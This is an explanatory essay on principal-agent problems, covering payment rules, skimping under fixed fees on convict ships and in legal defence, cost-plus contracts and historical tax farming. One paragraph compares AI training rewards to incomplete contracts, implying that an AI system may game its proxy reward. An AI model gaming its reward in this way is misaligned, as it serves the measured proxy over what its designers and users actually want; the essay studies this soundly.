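# How payment rules and proxy rewards turn agents against their principals

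## Principals, agents and payment rules

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something but cannot fully see the work or measure the result it cares about. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers, and as the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, writes that the bank made a profit of $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties, and that the damage to its reputation cost it far more.

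An objective is what the principal values, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the bank, it was lasting, profitable business from its customers. The number of products sold was a proxy, a measured quantity that determines pay in place of the objective. A payment rule is the function that converts the measured result into the agent's pay. Economists call it gaming when a human agent raises the proxy by means that do not serve the objective, as the managers did. The same terms apply to clients and their lawyers, patients and their doctors, shareholders and chief executives, and rulers and their tax collectors.

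If the principal could see exactly what the agent did and prove it in court, it could pay only for the right action. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, uses this case as its benchmark. Usually the principal cannot observe or prove this much. Hidden action (also called moral hazard) means that nobody watches the agent, or that nobody could describe the right action in advance or prove afterwards which action the agent took. Hidden information (adverse selection) means that when the two sign the contract, the agent already knows something the principal does not, such as how hard the work will be or how much revenue a district can yield.

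Any contract has to satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the agent be willing to accept the contract, so expected pay, less the cost of the effort and of any risk, must be at least as good as the agent's best alternative. The incentive constraint requires that, once the agent has accepted, the action the principal intends leaves the agent at least as well off as every other available action. In Holmström's formulation, the principal proposes an effort and a payment rule together, such that the agent would choose that effort under that rule. Asking for more effort than the rule makes worthwhile achieves nothing. An agent who expects heavier work or more risk will also want more money before signing, so the principal has to pay for any burden the contract places on the agent.

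### The linear payment rule

The simplest rule that can express most real contracts is a straight line:

pay = a + b × measured result

Here a is a fixed sum, positive or negative, and b is the piece rate, the amount the agent gets per unit of the proxy. A higher b is a stronger incentive. When the measured result is money, b is the agent's share of it.

The theory does not imply that a linear payment rule is best in general. The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that in the standard model, with normally distributed luck, a flat wage plus a severe punishment for very bad results can come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome. That result depends on an agent who acts once and cannot observe interim results. Holmström's counterexample is a salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who has already reached the target, or is too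 far short to reach it, delays sales to get a head start on the next month. A linear rule pays the same for one more sale on any day, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying it.

Different values of a and b give three familiar contracts. If b = 0, the agent receives a fixed wage or fee whatever the result. If b is between 0 and 1, the two parties share the result, as a landlord and a sharecropper share a harvest. If b = 1 and a is negative, the agent keeps the whole result and pays the principal a fixed rent. Revenue farming is a lease of this kind, in which the agent rents the right to collect a tax or other revenue. Historians call it tax farming when the revenue is a tax.

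Governments have used every one of these payment rules. In *Tax Collection in History*, Coşgel and Miceli (2007) sort the historical cases by payment rule, whereas earlier work had mostly focused on whether the collectors were officials or private persons. Republican Rome was auctioning the right to collect taxes as early as the third century BC. From the 1680s, Prussia gave the officials who collected excise in its cities a share of the takings. England gave the job of collecting customs and excise to salaried staff in the late seventeenth century.

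Coşgel and Miceli explain this variety by what each contract requires the government to measure. In their model, revenue is the tax base multiplied by a function of the collector's effort. A government that pays a wage has to monitor that effort, which costs more as effort rises. A government that takes a share has to establish afterwards how much the collector actually took in. A government that charges a rent has to know the base beforehand, so that it can set a sum low enough for a collector to accept and high enough to be worth having. An auction can shift this last task to the bidders, who estimate the base themselves and, if they compete hard enough, bid away any advantage from their local knowledge.

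On this view, share contracts were rare because revenue was hard to verify. Farm produce came in different sizes and degrees of ripeness, in local units, and a collector could bribe the official who counted it. The Prussian excise was an exception because revenue in the cities was cheap to measure. The evidence for these costs comes from circumstances, not from accounts of what governments spent on measuring, so it is better evidence that measurement mattered than of how much it mattered.

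### One task, worked through

Suppose effort e produces output worth 10e and costs the agent e²/2, both measured in the same currency, and the agent's best alternative is worth nothing. Output is easy to measure and, for now, is exactly what the principal values.

Under the linear rule, the agent's pay less the cost of effort is a + 10be − e²/2. Each extra unit of effort adds 10b to the agent's pay, and at effort e a small increase costs the agent e per unit, so the agent stops at e = 10b. Output is then 100b and the effort costs 50b², so the joint surplus, which is output less the cost of effort, is 100b − 50b². The last column below gives the lowest fixed part a that the agent will accept, which leaves the whole surplus to the principal.

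| Share b | Effort | Output | Cost of effort | Joint surplus | Fixed part a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 40.5 | 49.5 | −40.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

The surplus is highest at b = 1. At any other share it is lower by 50(1 − b)², so the loss is small near a full share (0.5 at b = 0.9) and grows faster further away. Raising the share above 1 is also wasteful, because the agent then works so hard that the last units of effort cost more than they produce. At b = 1.5 the surplus is back down to 37.5.

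The fixed part, a, does not affect the total surplus. As Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* for linear contracts in general, it only divides that surplus between the parties. In this example, only b enters the incentive constraint, and a determines whether the agent accepts the contract.

Real workers respond to b in roughly this way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company where output per worker rose by 44 percent after a switch from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the rise came from the average worker producing more, and the other half came from more productive people choosing to work there, which reflects the participation constraint. A field experiment in a tree-planting firm found gains of more than 20 percent. Output is easy to count in both jobs.

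The zero in the first row applies only to an unsupervised wage. Coşgel and Miceli's wage contract includes monitoring, which costs s for each unit of effort. In the example, the principal would then ask for effort of 10 − s, and the surplus after paying for monitoring would be (10 − s)²/2. With s = 1 the surplus is 40.5, which is better than under a half share, but with s = 2 it falls to 32, which is worse. A supervised wage can therefore produce a larger surplus than a share where monitoring is cheap. Coşgel and Miceli use this to explain part of the spread of salaried tax collection as states became better at monitoring their officials.

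Fixed rents have a particular advantage when the base varies. Suppose a unit of effort brings in 6 in a bad year and 14 in a good one, with equal chances. A collector who has to choose effort without knowing which year it is will choose 10, for an expected surplus of 50 as before. A collector who knows the base and keeps the whole revenue will choose 6 in a bad year and 14 in a good one, which raises the expected surplus to 58. Measuring the base in advance is therefore worth up to 8, and would be worth more if the base fluctuated more. Coşgel and Miceli use this to explain why rents were more common for customs duties, which moved with foreign trade and war, than for steadier excises.

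### Making the agent the residual claimant

The residual claimant is whoever keeps what is left after all fixed payments. At b = 1 that is the agent, and the hidden-action problem seems to disappear. The agent bears the full cost of effort and receives its full benefit, so the choice that is best for the agent is also best for both parties together. The principal collects a rent of 50 and does not have to watch the work or measure the output. Oddly, in Coşgel and Miceli's model the best "share" for a collector who does not mind risk is the whole of the revenue, which leaves the government paying to measure something that no longer affects what it receives. Adam Smith complained in the eighteenth century that sharecropping, in which b is below 1, gave tenants too little incentive to improve the land.

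Hidden information makes it hard to set the rent, but it need not distort the collector's effort. If the collector knows that the year is good and the government does not, a rent of 18 still produces the right effort, but the collector keeps 80 of the 98 that the year is worth. A rent of 98 would capture everything in good years, but no collector would accept it in bad ones. An auction helps the government set the rent.

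Economists have long known that this solution depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent has enough money to pay the rent. If the agent in the example has none, and nobody will trust a promise to pay later, then a cannot go below zero and the principal's only income is its share of the output, 100b(1 − b). This income is largest at b = 0.5, where the principal gets 25 and the agent 12.5. The remaining 12.5 of the possible surplus is never produced.

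The agent must also not mind risk. Output depends on luck as well as effort, and at b = 1 the agent bears all of the risk. In the linear model, the cost of this risk is half of b² times the agent's risk aversion times the variance of output. If risk aversion times variance is 100, the best share in the example falls to 0.5, which gives a surplus of 25. At b = 1 the surplus is zero, because the cost of risk offsets the whole gain from effort. The classic theory of incentive pay is largely about this tradeoff between effort and insurance. In that theory, the best b is lower when agents are more risk-averse or measures are noisier.

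A high b is expensive when the agent is poor or risk-averse, but neither condition gives the agent a reason to harm the principal. For that, a third assumption has to fail: that the principal cares only about measured output and what it pays out. Economists long built this assumption into their models without comment. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, calls it strong but unremarked, and blames the word "output", which makes everything the principal cares about sound easy to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when nobody can observe the principal's benefit well enough, the agent cannot become the residual claimant by taking over that benefit in exchange for a rent, and incentives go wrong even if the agent is risk-neutral.

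In such a case, the principal can hand over only the proxy. An agent who keeps all of the proxy has the strongest possible reason to raise it and no reason to protect anything else. A tax farmer keeps this year's revenue but has no stake in the taxpayers' ability to pay in later years, and the same is true of quality for a worker paid piece rates for quantity. Raising b from 0.5 to 1, which added 12.5 to the surplus in the example, can then reduce the surplus. Wells Fargo had this problem. Its managers had enough money and tolerance for risk to respond to their bonuses, and stronger bonuses would have given them more reason to open accounts that nobody wanted.

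Instead of pay, a trained AI system has a proxy reward, a numerical signal that stands in for what its designer wants. Training, for instance by reinforcement learning, pushes the system to increase that signal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function to a contract that cannot cover every case, and they regard the gaps as routine, for much the same reasons that contracts between people have gaps. They also apply the residual-claimant solution to AI, where "selling the firm" to the system would mean giving it the true human utility function, everything that people value with the right weights, but a designer who could write that down would not need a proxy.

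## Fixed fees and the incentive to skimp

Under a fixed fee, b is zero. The agent in the worked example then made no effort, but effort was all that agent could choose. A contractor also uses the fee to buy food, hire staff and maintain equipment. If the fee is 100 and the work costs 90, the contractor earns 10. If the contractor does the work for 80, it earns 20. The contractor is the residual claimant on costs, so it keeps any savings, while the principal bears their effect on quality.

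Principals like fixed prices because many savings do no harm, as when a contractor finds the same bread at a lower price. Skimping is cost-cutting that lowers quality in a way the contract does not rule out, because nobody foresaw it or nobody could prove it afterwards. Awarding the contract to the lowest bidder makes skimping more likely, since the firm that intends to skimp most can bid lowest. Hospitals that receive a fixed sum per patient, adjusted by diagnosis, have the same incentive to skimp.

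A salaried employee also has fixed pay but does not keep the savings. A prison cook on a salary may be lazy, but gains nothing by buying worse meat, because the money stays in the prison's budget. That makes a flat wage safer than it looks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that it is the best contract in some jobs. The difference is smaller when skimping mainly saves the agent time. A salaried lawyer who rushes a case may also benefit by getting an easier afternoon, though a lawyer on a flat fee can use that time to earn money from another client.

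### When to contract out

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) built a theory of contracting out on this difference, with prisons as their main example. A contract can specify the size of a cell, but it is much harder to specify how well guards will judge when to use force.

In their model, whoever runs the service can put effort e into finding ways to cut running costs by s(e), but these cuts also lower unspecified quality by d(e). The same person can put effort i into finding ways to raise quality by q(i). The parties cannot write either kind of improvement into the original contract, but once an idea exists, they can both see its value and bargain over it.

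A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, so it keeps all of s and ignores d. To profit from better quality it has to go back to the government for a higher price, and the two split the gain. A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the bargaining is over the saving net of the damage. The employee is also in a weaker position, because the government can replace the employee and still keep part of the benefit. If λ is the fraction of the benefit that the government would lose by doing so, the payoffs from these efforts are:

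contractor: s(e) + ½q(i) − cost of effort

employee: (λ/2) × [s(e) − d(e) + q(i)] − cost of effort

both parties together: s(e) − d(e) + q(i) − cost of effort

The contractor therefore works too hard at cutting costs and not hard enough at raising quality, while the employee does too little of both. As a numerical example, suppose savings are 10e, quality gains are 10i, the cost of effort is e²/2 + i²/2, and λ is one half. The table shows the joint surplus for different amounts of damage.

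| Quality lost per unit of cost saved | Best possible | Contractor | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87.5 | 43.8 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 50 | −12.5 | 21.9 |

The contractor puts 10 units of effort into cutting costs in every row, because someone else bears the damage to quality. The employee's effort falls from 2.5 to zero as the damage rises. With these numbers, the contractor is the better choice until each unit saved destroys about 0.63 units of quality.

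Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for in-house provision is strongest when cost cuts seriously harm quality, when quality has little room to improve, and when corruption in government procurement is a severe problem. They think the case is very strong for police and armed forces and reasonably persuasive for prisons, but favour private firms for refuse collection.

Part of this argument assumes that governments can replace their employees easily. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to economise to the government's willingness to top up their budgets when the money runs out. This alternative does not change the explanation of why contractors economise too much.

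### Convict transport to Australia

The British government paid contractors a fixed fee to carry prisoners by sea. *The Convict Ships* (Bateson, 1959) counts 158,702 convicts landed in Australia from Britain and Ireland between 1788 and 1868, mostly from merchant ships under contract. In August 1789 the government agreed terms with Camden, Calvert & King, a London shipping firm that also traded in slaves, for three ships of what became the Second Fleet. The firm would transport, feed and clothe each convict for £17 7s 6d (Botany Bay Men's *Two Ships Too Many* gives £17 17s 6d).

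The government owed this sum for every convict who boarded in England, whether or not the convict reached Australia. The firm could also sell any leftover food (Donaldson 2017, *Contracts and convicts*), so it made more money if fewer convicts survived.

The ships sailed in January 1790. They carried 1,026 convicts, including 20 picked up at the Cape of Good Hope. On Bateson's figures, 267 died on the voyage, and at least 486 of the 759 who landed were sick. Sturgess (2025), in *Australia's Death Fleet*, adds the deaths before sailing and in the four months after landing, which brings the total to more than 400.

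Sturgess examined sworn statements by 31 of the crew of the Neptune, the largest and deadliest of the ships. The statements need careful reading because some of the crew were suing for wages, and their lawyer gave several witnesses the same passages word for word. Sturgess puts more trust in details that only one witness gave.

One would expect many of those details under a flat fee. The carpenter had heard that the owners paid £1,600 for the ship, which had already made four voyages to India and China. They had not resealed its seams, so the convicts were often wet. They told the master, Donald Trail, not to use more food than the contract allowed, and the steward weighed out rations with light weights.

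A quick voyage also saved money. The owners expected Trail to sail to Australia without stopping, and Trail gave the convicts three pints of drinking water a day, compared with the First Fleet's usual four. The ships stopped once, at the Cape, because the naval agent on board ordered a stop when scurvy broke out. In Sydney, Trail opened a shop and, by one crew member's account, made about £600.

However, skimping was probably not the main cause of death. Sturgess thinks most of the dead were killed by typhus, which the convicts had brought from a prison hulk at Plymouth, with scurvy and dysentery contributing. Under John Marshall, a master with a good reputation, the Scarborough had a death rate almost as high as the Neptune's. Marshall had taken the same ship out in the First Fleet and lost under 1 percent of the convicts. The contract had changed between the two voyages, but the diseases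 brought on board had probably changed too, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The clearest evidence of skimping comes from the Queen, which sailed in the Third Fleet of 1791 under the same contractors. According to Bateson, an inquiry in Sydney heard that the officers had handed out 60 lb of beef when they owed 132 lb. The convicts arrived emaciated, but only 7 of the 155 had died. Deaths are therefore a poor measure of skimping, and a fall in deaths is only weak evidence that it has stopped.

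Many economics students learn a simpler version. In a textbook by Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, quoted by Econlib (2009), the government switches in 1793 from paying for each prisoner who boards to paying for each one who walks off the ship, and survival immediately rises to 99 percent. Econlib's *Incentives Matter* reports one death among 322 convicts on the first three ships under the new terms.

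The voyages of 1793 went very well, but the change in payment was smaller than the textbook suggests. A 1792 contract for Irish convicts, which Bateson describes, paid £17 for each convict embarked and £5 more for each one landed in satisfactory health. More than three quarters of the money still did not depend on survival. Precautions that raised survival from 75 to 100 percent would have earned the contractor only £1 5s more per convict embarked, before subtracting the cost of the precautions.

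The dates don't fit well either. Deaths had already fallen to 172 out of 1,860, or about 9 percent, in the Third Fleet, before the government offered any payment for survivors. They rose again on the Hillsborough, which sailed in 1798 under a contract that paid £18 per convict embarked and £4 10s 6d per convict landed. Of its 300 convicts, 95 died, a higher proportion than in the Second Fleet.

The Hillsborough also had typhus on board. Sturgess (2026), in *John Hunter*, traces it to Newgate prison and a hulk at Portsmouth, and finds that about 40 percent of the 90 men from the hulk died. The government, not the contractor, chose those men. In 1791, Treasury officials had already considered paying only for results. They expected contractors to refuse so much risk, so they proposed a flat rate plus a bonus for survivors, again a compromise between rewarding effort and insuring the contractor.

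*Convict Transportation to New South Wales, 1787–1849* (Sturgess, Rahman and Argyrous 2018) reports a major fall in mortality in 1800, after the government began to supervise ships' surgeons more closely. Sturgess gives death rates of 8.2 percent for 1796–1800, 3.1 percent for the next five years and 0.8 percent once naval surgeons began to sail as superintendents at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Much of the credit for the improvement around 1800 goes to Jeremiah Fitzpatrick, a former prison inspector who took charge of inspecting the ships in 1795. He sent sick men back, improved the ventilation and told surgeons what good care involved. From 1797 the government also supplied the food, so contractors could no longer save money by buying less of it.

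Fitzpatrick also brought back bonuses for surgeons, so this package still included payment by results. We can't tell from the figures how much inspection would have achieved without the bonuses. Paying for survivors ended the contractor's profit on a death, as Bateson points out, but people still died.

### Flat-fee defence lawyers

Modern evidence on fixed fees comes from lawyers who defend people too poor to hire their own. In *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, Lee (2021) studied a North Carolina pilot programme that in 2017 required six counties to pay private lawyers a flat fee per case for this work instead of an hourly rate. The state based the fees on the average hours that lawyers had spent on each type of case, so expected pay stayed about the same, but lawyers no longer earned more for spending an extra hour on a case.

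Lee compared how outcomes changed in the six counties with how they changed in counties that kept hourly pay. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effects of statewide trends and of fixed differences between counties, on the assumption that outcomes in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

| Outcome | Change under flat fees | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Hours reported per case | | −11.4% |
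| Time from assignment to end of case | | −25% |
| Case closed on day of first meeting | +4.3 points | +35.8% |
| Conviction | +4.7 points | +11% |
| Conviction on the most serious original charge | +4.6 points | +15.3% |
| Charges dismissed or reduced | −3.7 points | −5.3% |
| Incarceration | +4.6 points | +36.5% |

Convictions rose because more defendants pleaded guilty. Reported hours are the weakest measure of effort, because only lawyers paid by the hour have a reason to overstate them. Some of the 11 percent drop could therefore reflect more honest reporting. The dates of meetings and judgments are harder to distort, and they also suggest that lawyers put in less effort. Lee found no significant overall change in which lawyers took the cases, although those with steady private work became less likely to continue.

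Because only six counties switched, a chance local event could look like an effect of the fee. To check for this, Lee repeatedly picked six of the 80 counties in the sample at random, treated them as if they had switched, and compared the resulting estimates with the real ones. The main results held up.

An earlier study by Schwall, which Lee discusses, found a larger fall in hours, 48 percent, after South Carolina moved the whole state to flat-fee contracts. Schwall found no effect on outcomes for defendants, whereas Lee did. The statewide switch left no counties on the old rule for comparison, so Lee's design is stronger for measuring outcomes, though it covers few places.

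More convictions do not by themselves prove worse justice, and hourly pay may encourage lawyers to spend more time than a case needs. But a lawyer who closes a case on the day of the first meeting has little time to look at the evidence. Most US states ban fees that depend on the result of a criminal case, so they cannot pay lawyers for good outcomes instead.

### Cost-plus contracts

An hourly rate pays for what the agent puts in. Cost-plus contracts do the same for all spending: the principal reimburses the agent's costs and adds a fee. If the principal repays a fraction r of the cost, then

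profit = fee − (1 − r) × cost

| Contract | r | Effect of one more dollar of cost on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 0 | −$1.00 |
| Half of the cost shared | 0.5 | −$0.50 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee | 1 | 0 |
| Cost plus 5 percent | 1.05 | +$0.05 |

The contract in the last row rewards overspending, the opposite of skimping. The contractor earns $5 million if it spends $100 million on a job, and $6 million if it spends $120 million on the same job. The US government used contracts with percentage fees in the First World War, when it wanted work done quickly and nobody could predict the cost. Congress prohibited them in defence legislation in 1940, and the ban still applies to federal procurement. The Supreme Court explained the reason in *Muschany v. United States* (1945): a contractor with a binding promise of reimbursement has an incentive to pay liberally for everything, because higher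 costs mean a higher fee.

Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts remain legal. The government may set the fee as a percentage of the estimated cost before work begins, because an overrun will not increase the fee. The contractor then gains nothing directly from waste and nothing from avoiding it.

A principal may accept waste when quality matters and is hard to specify. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole make this argument in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). In their model, the principal can see how much the supplier spent but not whether a high cost comes from waste or care, so any rule that penalizes waste also penalizes care.

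Suppose a better component costs $4 more and is worth $10 more to the principal, and the supplier expects $1 of future business from using it. Under a fixed price, the supplier loses $3 by choosing it. If the principal reimburses 90 percent of costs, the supplier pays 40 cents and comes out 60 cents ahead. Reimbursement lets a weak motive, such as reputation, affect the supplier's choice, although it does not itself reward quality.

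Reimbursing costs also gives the supplier less reason to look for harmless savings, so the best contract depends on whether buyers can judge quality before they buy. If they can, sales reveal quality, and the principal can reward sales while still giving the supplier a strong incentive to cut costs. If quality shows only after purchase, the supplier's concern for future business has to keep quality up, and a strong incentive to cut costs can outweigh that concern. Laffont and Tirole find that the case for reimbursing costs is then stronger, especially if the supplier cares little about the future.

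The earliest convict voyages had contracts closer to this end of the range. For the First Fleet of 1787, the government paid the shipbroker William Richards ten shillings per ton per month for the ships and a separate daily rate per person for food. Donaldson classes the arrangement as mainly cost-plus, which slightly understates the incentive to skimp, since a contractor paid a daily rate for food can still profit from short rations. But Richards hoped for more contracts and spent more on provisions than this one required. A little over 3 percent of the convicts died on the voyage.

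Richards also supplied the Lady Juliana, which left England in July 1789 with female convicts, on a similar monthly rate. The voyage took more than ten months, with long stops for fresh food, compared with about 160 days for the Second Fleet. Five women died. Women on convict ships in these years generally died at less than a third of the rate of men, so the contracts can explain only part of the difference in deaths. But delay cost the contractor much less under the monthly rate than it would have under a fixed fee.

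It cost the government more. Donaldson puts the price of the First Fleet at about 110 million Australian dollars in today's money. The bill angered the Treasury, and for the Second Fleet the government offered a flat rate per head and took the lowest bid.

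## Revenue farming and the incentive to take too much

A revenue farmer pays the ruler a fixed rent and keeps any revenue above the rent and the cost of collection. The farmer therefore profits by collecting more, while a contractor on a fixed fee profits by spending less. The ruler's risk is that the farmer will take so much that taxpayers have less to give in later years, or revolt.

A ruler leased out the right to collect a particular tax in a particular place for a set number of years, either at auction or at a negotiated rent. The farmer usually paid part of the rent in advance and the rest in instalments, collected the tax with hired staff or through subcontractors, and kept whatever was left. Balla and Johnson (2009), in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*, describe the safeguards that sixteenth-century rulers added. An Ottoman farmer needed guarantors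 who pledged their property or their persons for the instalments. French law limited the number of investors in each farm and gave them unlimited liability, which made it hard for bidders to form a cartel.

The same tax is worth more to some collectors than to others, since one with local connections spends less on collecting it. In an ascending auction, the winner pays about as much as the second-highest bidder would have paid. Suppose the tax's value to each bidder, after collection costs, is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. With two bidders, the winner on average values the tax at 83 and pays 67. With nine, those averages rise to 95 and 90.

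A ruler who negotiates with a single group gives up the competition between bidders. *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) models such a group as collecting at average cost, which makes the tax worth 75 in this example. If the ruler collected directly, he would do as badly as the worst bidder and get 50. The two sides split the gain of 25 equally, so the ruler receives 62.5 and the farmers keep 12.5. If the ruler cares only about revenue, the auction is better.

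In Coşgel and Miceli's model, the tax farmer, as the residual claimant, puts in the effort that maximizes revenue net of collection costs, regardless of how the two sides set the rent. But in this model, harsh collection one year does not shrink the tax base the next, and taxpayers' losses do not count as a cost.

### Harm to taxpayers

*The Transition from Tax farming to Public Tax Collection* (Jaaidane, 2019) adds the taxpayers' choice between paying and evading to the model. A subject who pays the tax t gets the state's protection. A subject who evades it saves t, but has a probability p of paying a fine s and also expects to lose x through weaker protection. People therefore evade when x is less than t − ps. If the tax is 30, the fine is 50 and the chance of detection is 0.2, everyone who expects to lose less than 20 through weaker protection evades.

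The collector chooses the tax and the amount of policing, which costs δp²/2. The two rules for policing are:

collector who keeps the revenue: s = δp

planner who cares about taxpayers: ηs = δp

Here η is the percentage fall in the number of people who pay when the gain from evasion, t − ps, rises by 1 percent. It lies between 0 and 1 at the planner's choice. If η is one half, the farmer polices twice as hard as the planner would. The farmer also sets a higher tax.

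Part of this difference arises because Jaaidane assumes a planner who needs only enough money to pay for enforcement, while a real government with an army to feed would also tax more heavily. Farmers also could not always choose the tax rate. Balla and Johnson note that French farms had defined rates, which taxpayers often disputed in tax courts. A French farmer therefore had more freedom to police too hard than to charge too much. According to Priks's *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005), Toma and Toma reached a similar conclusion about policing in 1992. In their account, farmers detect too much evasion because they ignore the burden on taxpayers, whereas salaried officials have reason to shirk.

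In Jaaidane's model, the farmer does exactly what a king who cared only about profit would do, so such a king has no complaint, even though taxpayers object. The farmer and the king want different things only if the king also cares about something that this year's takings do not measure, such as next year's revenue.

### Lease length and the future tax base

Suppose a farming district has a tax base of 100. A collector can take 40 a year and leave the peasants enough seed and animals to plant again. If the collector takes 60, the peasants have to sell their oxen, and the base falls to 20 the next year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that collecting costs nothing and that money next year is worth as much as money now.

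A farmer with a one-year lease takes 60. The next farmer starts with a base of 20 and takes the same proportion, 12, so together they collect 72. A farmer with a two-year lease does better by taking 40 in the first year and 60 in the second, for a total of 100. This farmer protects the base in the first year but strips it in the second, because the next farmer will bear the damage.

The table extends the example to four years, assuming that the same proportions apply to a smaller base.

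| Arrangement | Taken each year | Total | Base left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four one-year leases | 60, 12, 2.4, 0.5 | 74.9 | 0.2 |
| Two two-year leases | 40, 60, 8, 12 | 120 | 4 |
| One four-year lease | 40, 40, 40, 60 | 180 | 20 |
| Ruler takes 40 a year | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 100 |

The farmers do not bear the cost of this damage. If they compete for the lease, each bids what the district will yield during that lease, so the ruler receives 60 for the first one-year lease and only 12 for the second, instead of the 100 a single two-year lease would have brought. A ruler could limit the farmer's takings to 40, but would then have to check them, and revenue farming had appealed to rulers partly because it made such checks unnecessary.

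A long lease protects the base only if the farmer expects to keep it. Let q be the chance that the two-year farmer still has the lease in the second year. Holding back brings in 40 + 60q on average, while stripping the base at once brings in 60 + 12q. Holding back therefore brings in more only if q is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. Below that, the farmer does better by stripping the base in the first year, just as under a one-year lease.

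Rulers did break leases. Using records of 134 Ottoman farms between 1534 and 1687, Balla and Johnson estimate that each extra year in the written term kept the farmer in place only about three months longer. Of 206 contracts between 1535 and 1620, about a tenth ended within a year. Four partnerships held the Salonica salt works in succession during 1618. Some leases ended because the partners fell out, so the records do not measure the sultan's conduct alone, but a farmer deciding how much to take would have cared about either risk.

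Revenue farmers had a clear incentive to overexploit the land, but there is much less evidence about the damage they did, and nobody has shown how extensive it was. Aydoğmuş and Kırmızıkuşak, in *A Game-Theoretical Analysis of Land Use in the Early Modern Ottoman Empire*, say that the literature has mostly ignored overexploitation under revenue-farming contracts and concentrated on auction prices and outside shocks.

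### The ratchet effect

A revenue farmer who hopes to renew a lease has a reason to collect less, because the ruler learns from high takings that the district can bear a higher rent. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which an agent avoids good results because they raise the target.

Suppose a farmer makes a profit of 15 a year and finds a way to collect 20 more each year at an extra cost of 12. If the rent is fixed for two years, profit rises to 23 a year, or 46 in total. If the ruler instead sees the first year's takings and adds 20 to the second year's rent, the farmer makes 23 and then 3. That total of 26 is less than the 30 the farmer would make by leaving the extra revenue uncollected. Fixing the rent for longer removes the problem until the last years of the lease.

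The ratchet effect works against the incentive to strip the tax base. A farmer who will stay may under-collect to keep the next rent low, which costs the ruler revenue but is easier on the taxpayers. One who will leave next year has no such reason to hold back and takes as much as possible.

In the nineteenth century, Ottoman governments adopted rules with a ratchet, under which higher takings raised a tax farmer's later rent. Özbek (2018), in *Tax Farming in the Nineteenth-Century Ottoman Empire*, describes leases from the 1840s with a rent based on the average of earlier years' takings. By the early 1850s, the average covered five years. Averaging spreads out the rent increase without reducing its total. An extra 20 collected in one year adds 4 to the rent in each of the next five years, so a farmer who keeps the lease pays back the whole 20.

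Earlier Ottoman revenue farmers had to match any higher rent that someone offered during their lease or lose the farm. This gave them a reason to hide how much a district yielded. Balla and Johnson's evidence covers rents and broken leases, but it does not show how much revenue the farmers hid or left uncollected.

### Farmers and governors in Republican Rome

In the Roman provinces, companies of private contractors called publicani bid for the right to collect taxes, usually for five years, and paid the treasury in advance. *Tax collection in the Roman Empire* (Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller, 2022) argues that this system worked well for Rome for many decades. The Republic had no census of its provinces and no staff to collect taxes there, but the auctions gave it a predictable income. After 167 BC, Roman citizens paid little or no tax, so the burden fell mainly on conquered peoples.

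The governor of each province was supposed to restrain the farmers. Governors were elected magistrates who received no salary, controlled the courts and the troops, and rarely held the same post twice. Many ignored the farmers' abuses or shared in the profits. The orator Cicero described such collusion when he prosecuted Gaius Verres, a governor of Sicily. When communities could not pay, the farmers also lent them money at very high interest, and so could profit from taxes too heavy to pay.

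Supervision failed because the supervisor had the same incentive as the farmer. Both would soon leave the province and would not suffer from its later poverty. A five-year lease gave the farmer some reason to protect the tax base, but a governor with only a short time to get rich might not wait for future revenue.

Augustus, who became the first emperor in 27 BC, introduced censuses, appointed and dismissed the governors of most provinces himself, and sent salaried agents to watch the collectors. A census gives officials an independent estimate of what people can pay, so they can more easily tell when a farmer has taken too much. For some new indirect taxes, farmers paid the state a percentage of what they collected instead of a sum agreed in advance. This was possible because the state's agents could check how much the farmers had collected.

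Augustus let tax farming continue under supervision in at least some provinces. Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller conclude that collections rose and abuses fell, but they give no revenue series to show how much collections rose. Augustus had also ended a century of civil conflict, and peace alone could have raised revenue.

They also discuss the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a "stationary bandit", who expects to keep robbing the same people, protects them better than a bandit who moves on. They doubt that this explains the reforms, because the Senate represented the state and was already stationary. But the tax farmers and governors who decided how much to take did move on, and Olson's argument fits the Roman case better when applied to them. An emperor who expected to rule for life had more reason to care about the provinces' future revenue, and now had the power to dismiss governors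 who ignored it.

### Ottoman leases for life

Ottoman rulers tried to solve the problem by changing the length of the lease. *Institutional Change and the Longevity of the Ottoman Empire, 1500–1800* (Pamuk 2004) explains that until the late sixteenth century most rural taxes went to cavalrymen, who collected them mainly in kind and spent them locally on soldiers. When the government needed cash for larger permanent armies, it began to auction more of these taxes in Istanbul. During the seventeenth century it lengthened leases from one year to five, and sometimes more, and demanded a growing share of the price in advance. From 1695 it sold leases that lasted for the buyer's lifetime, called malikane, in return for a large initial payment and smaller annual ones.

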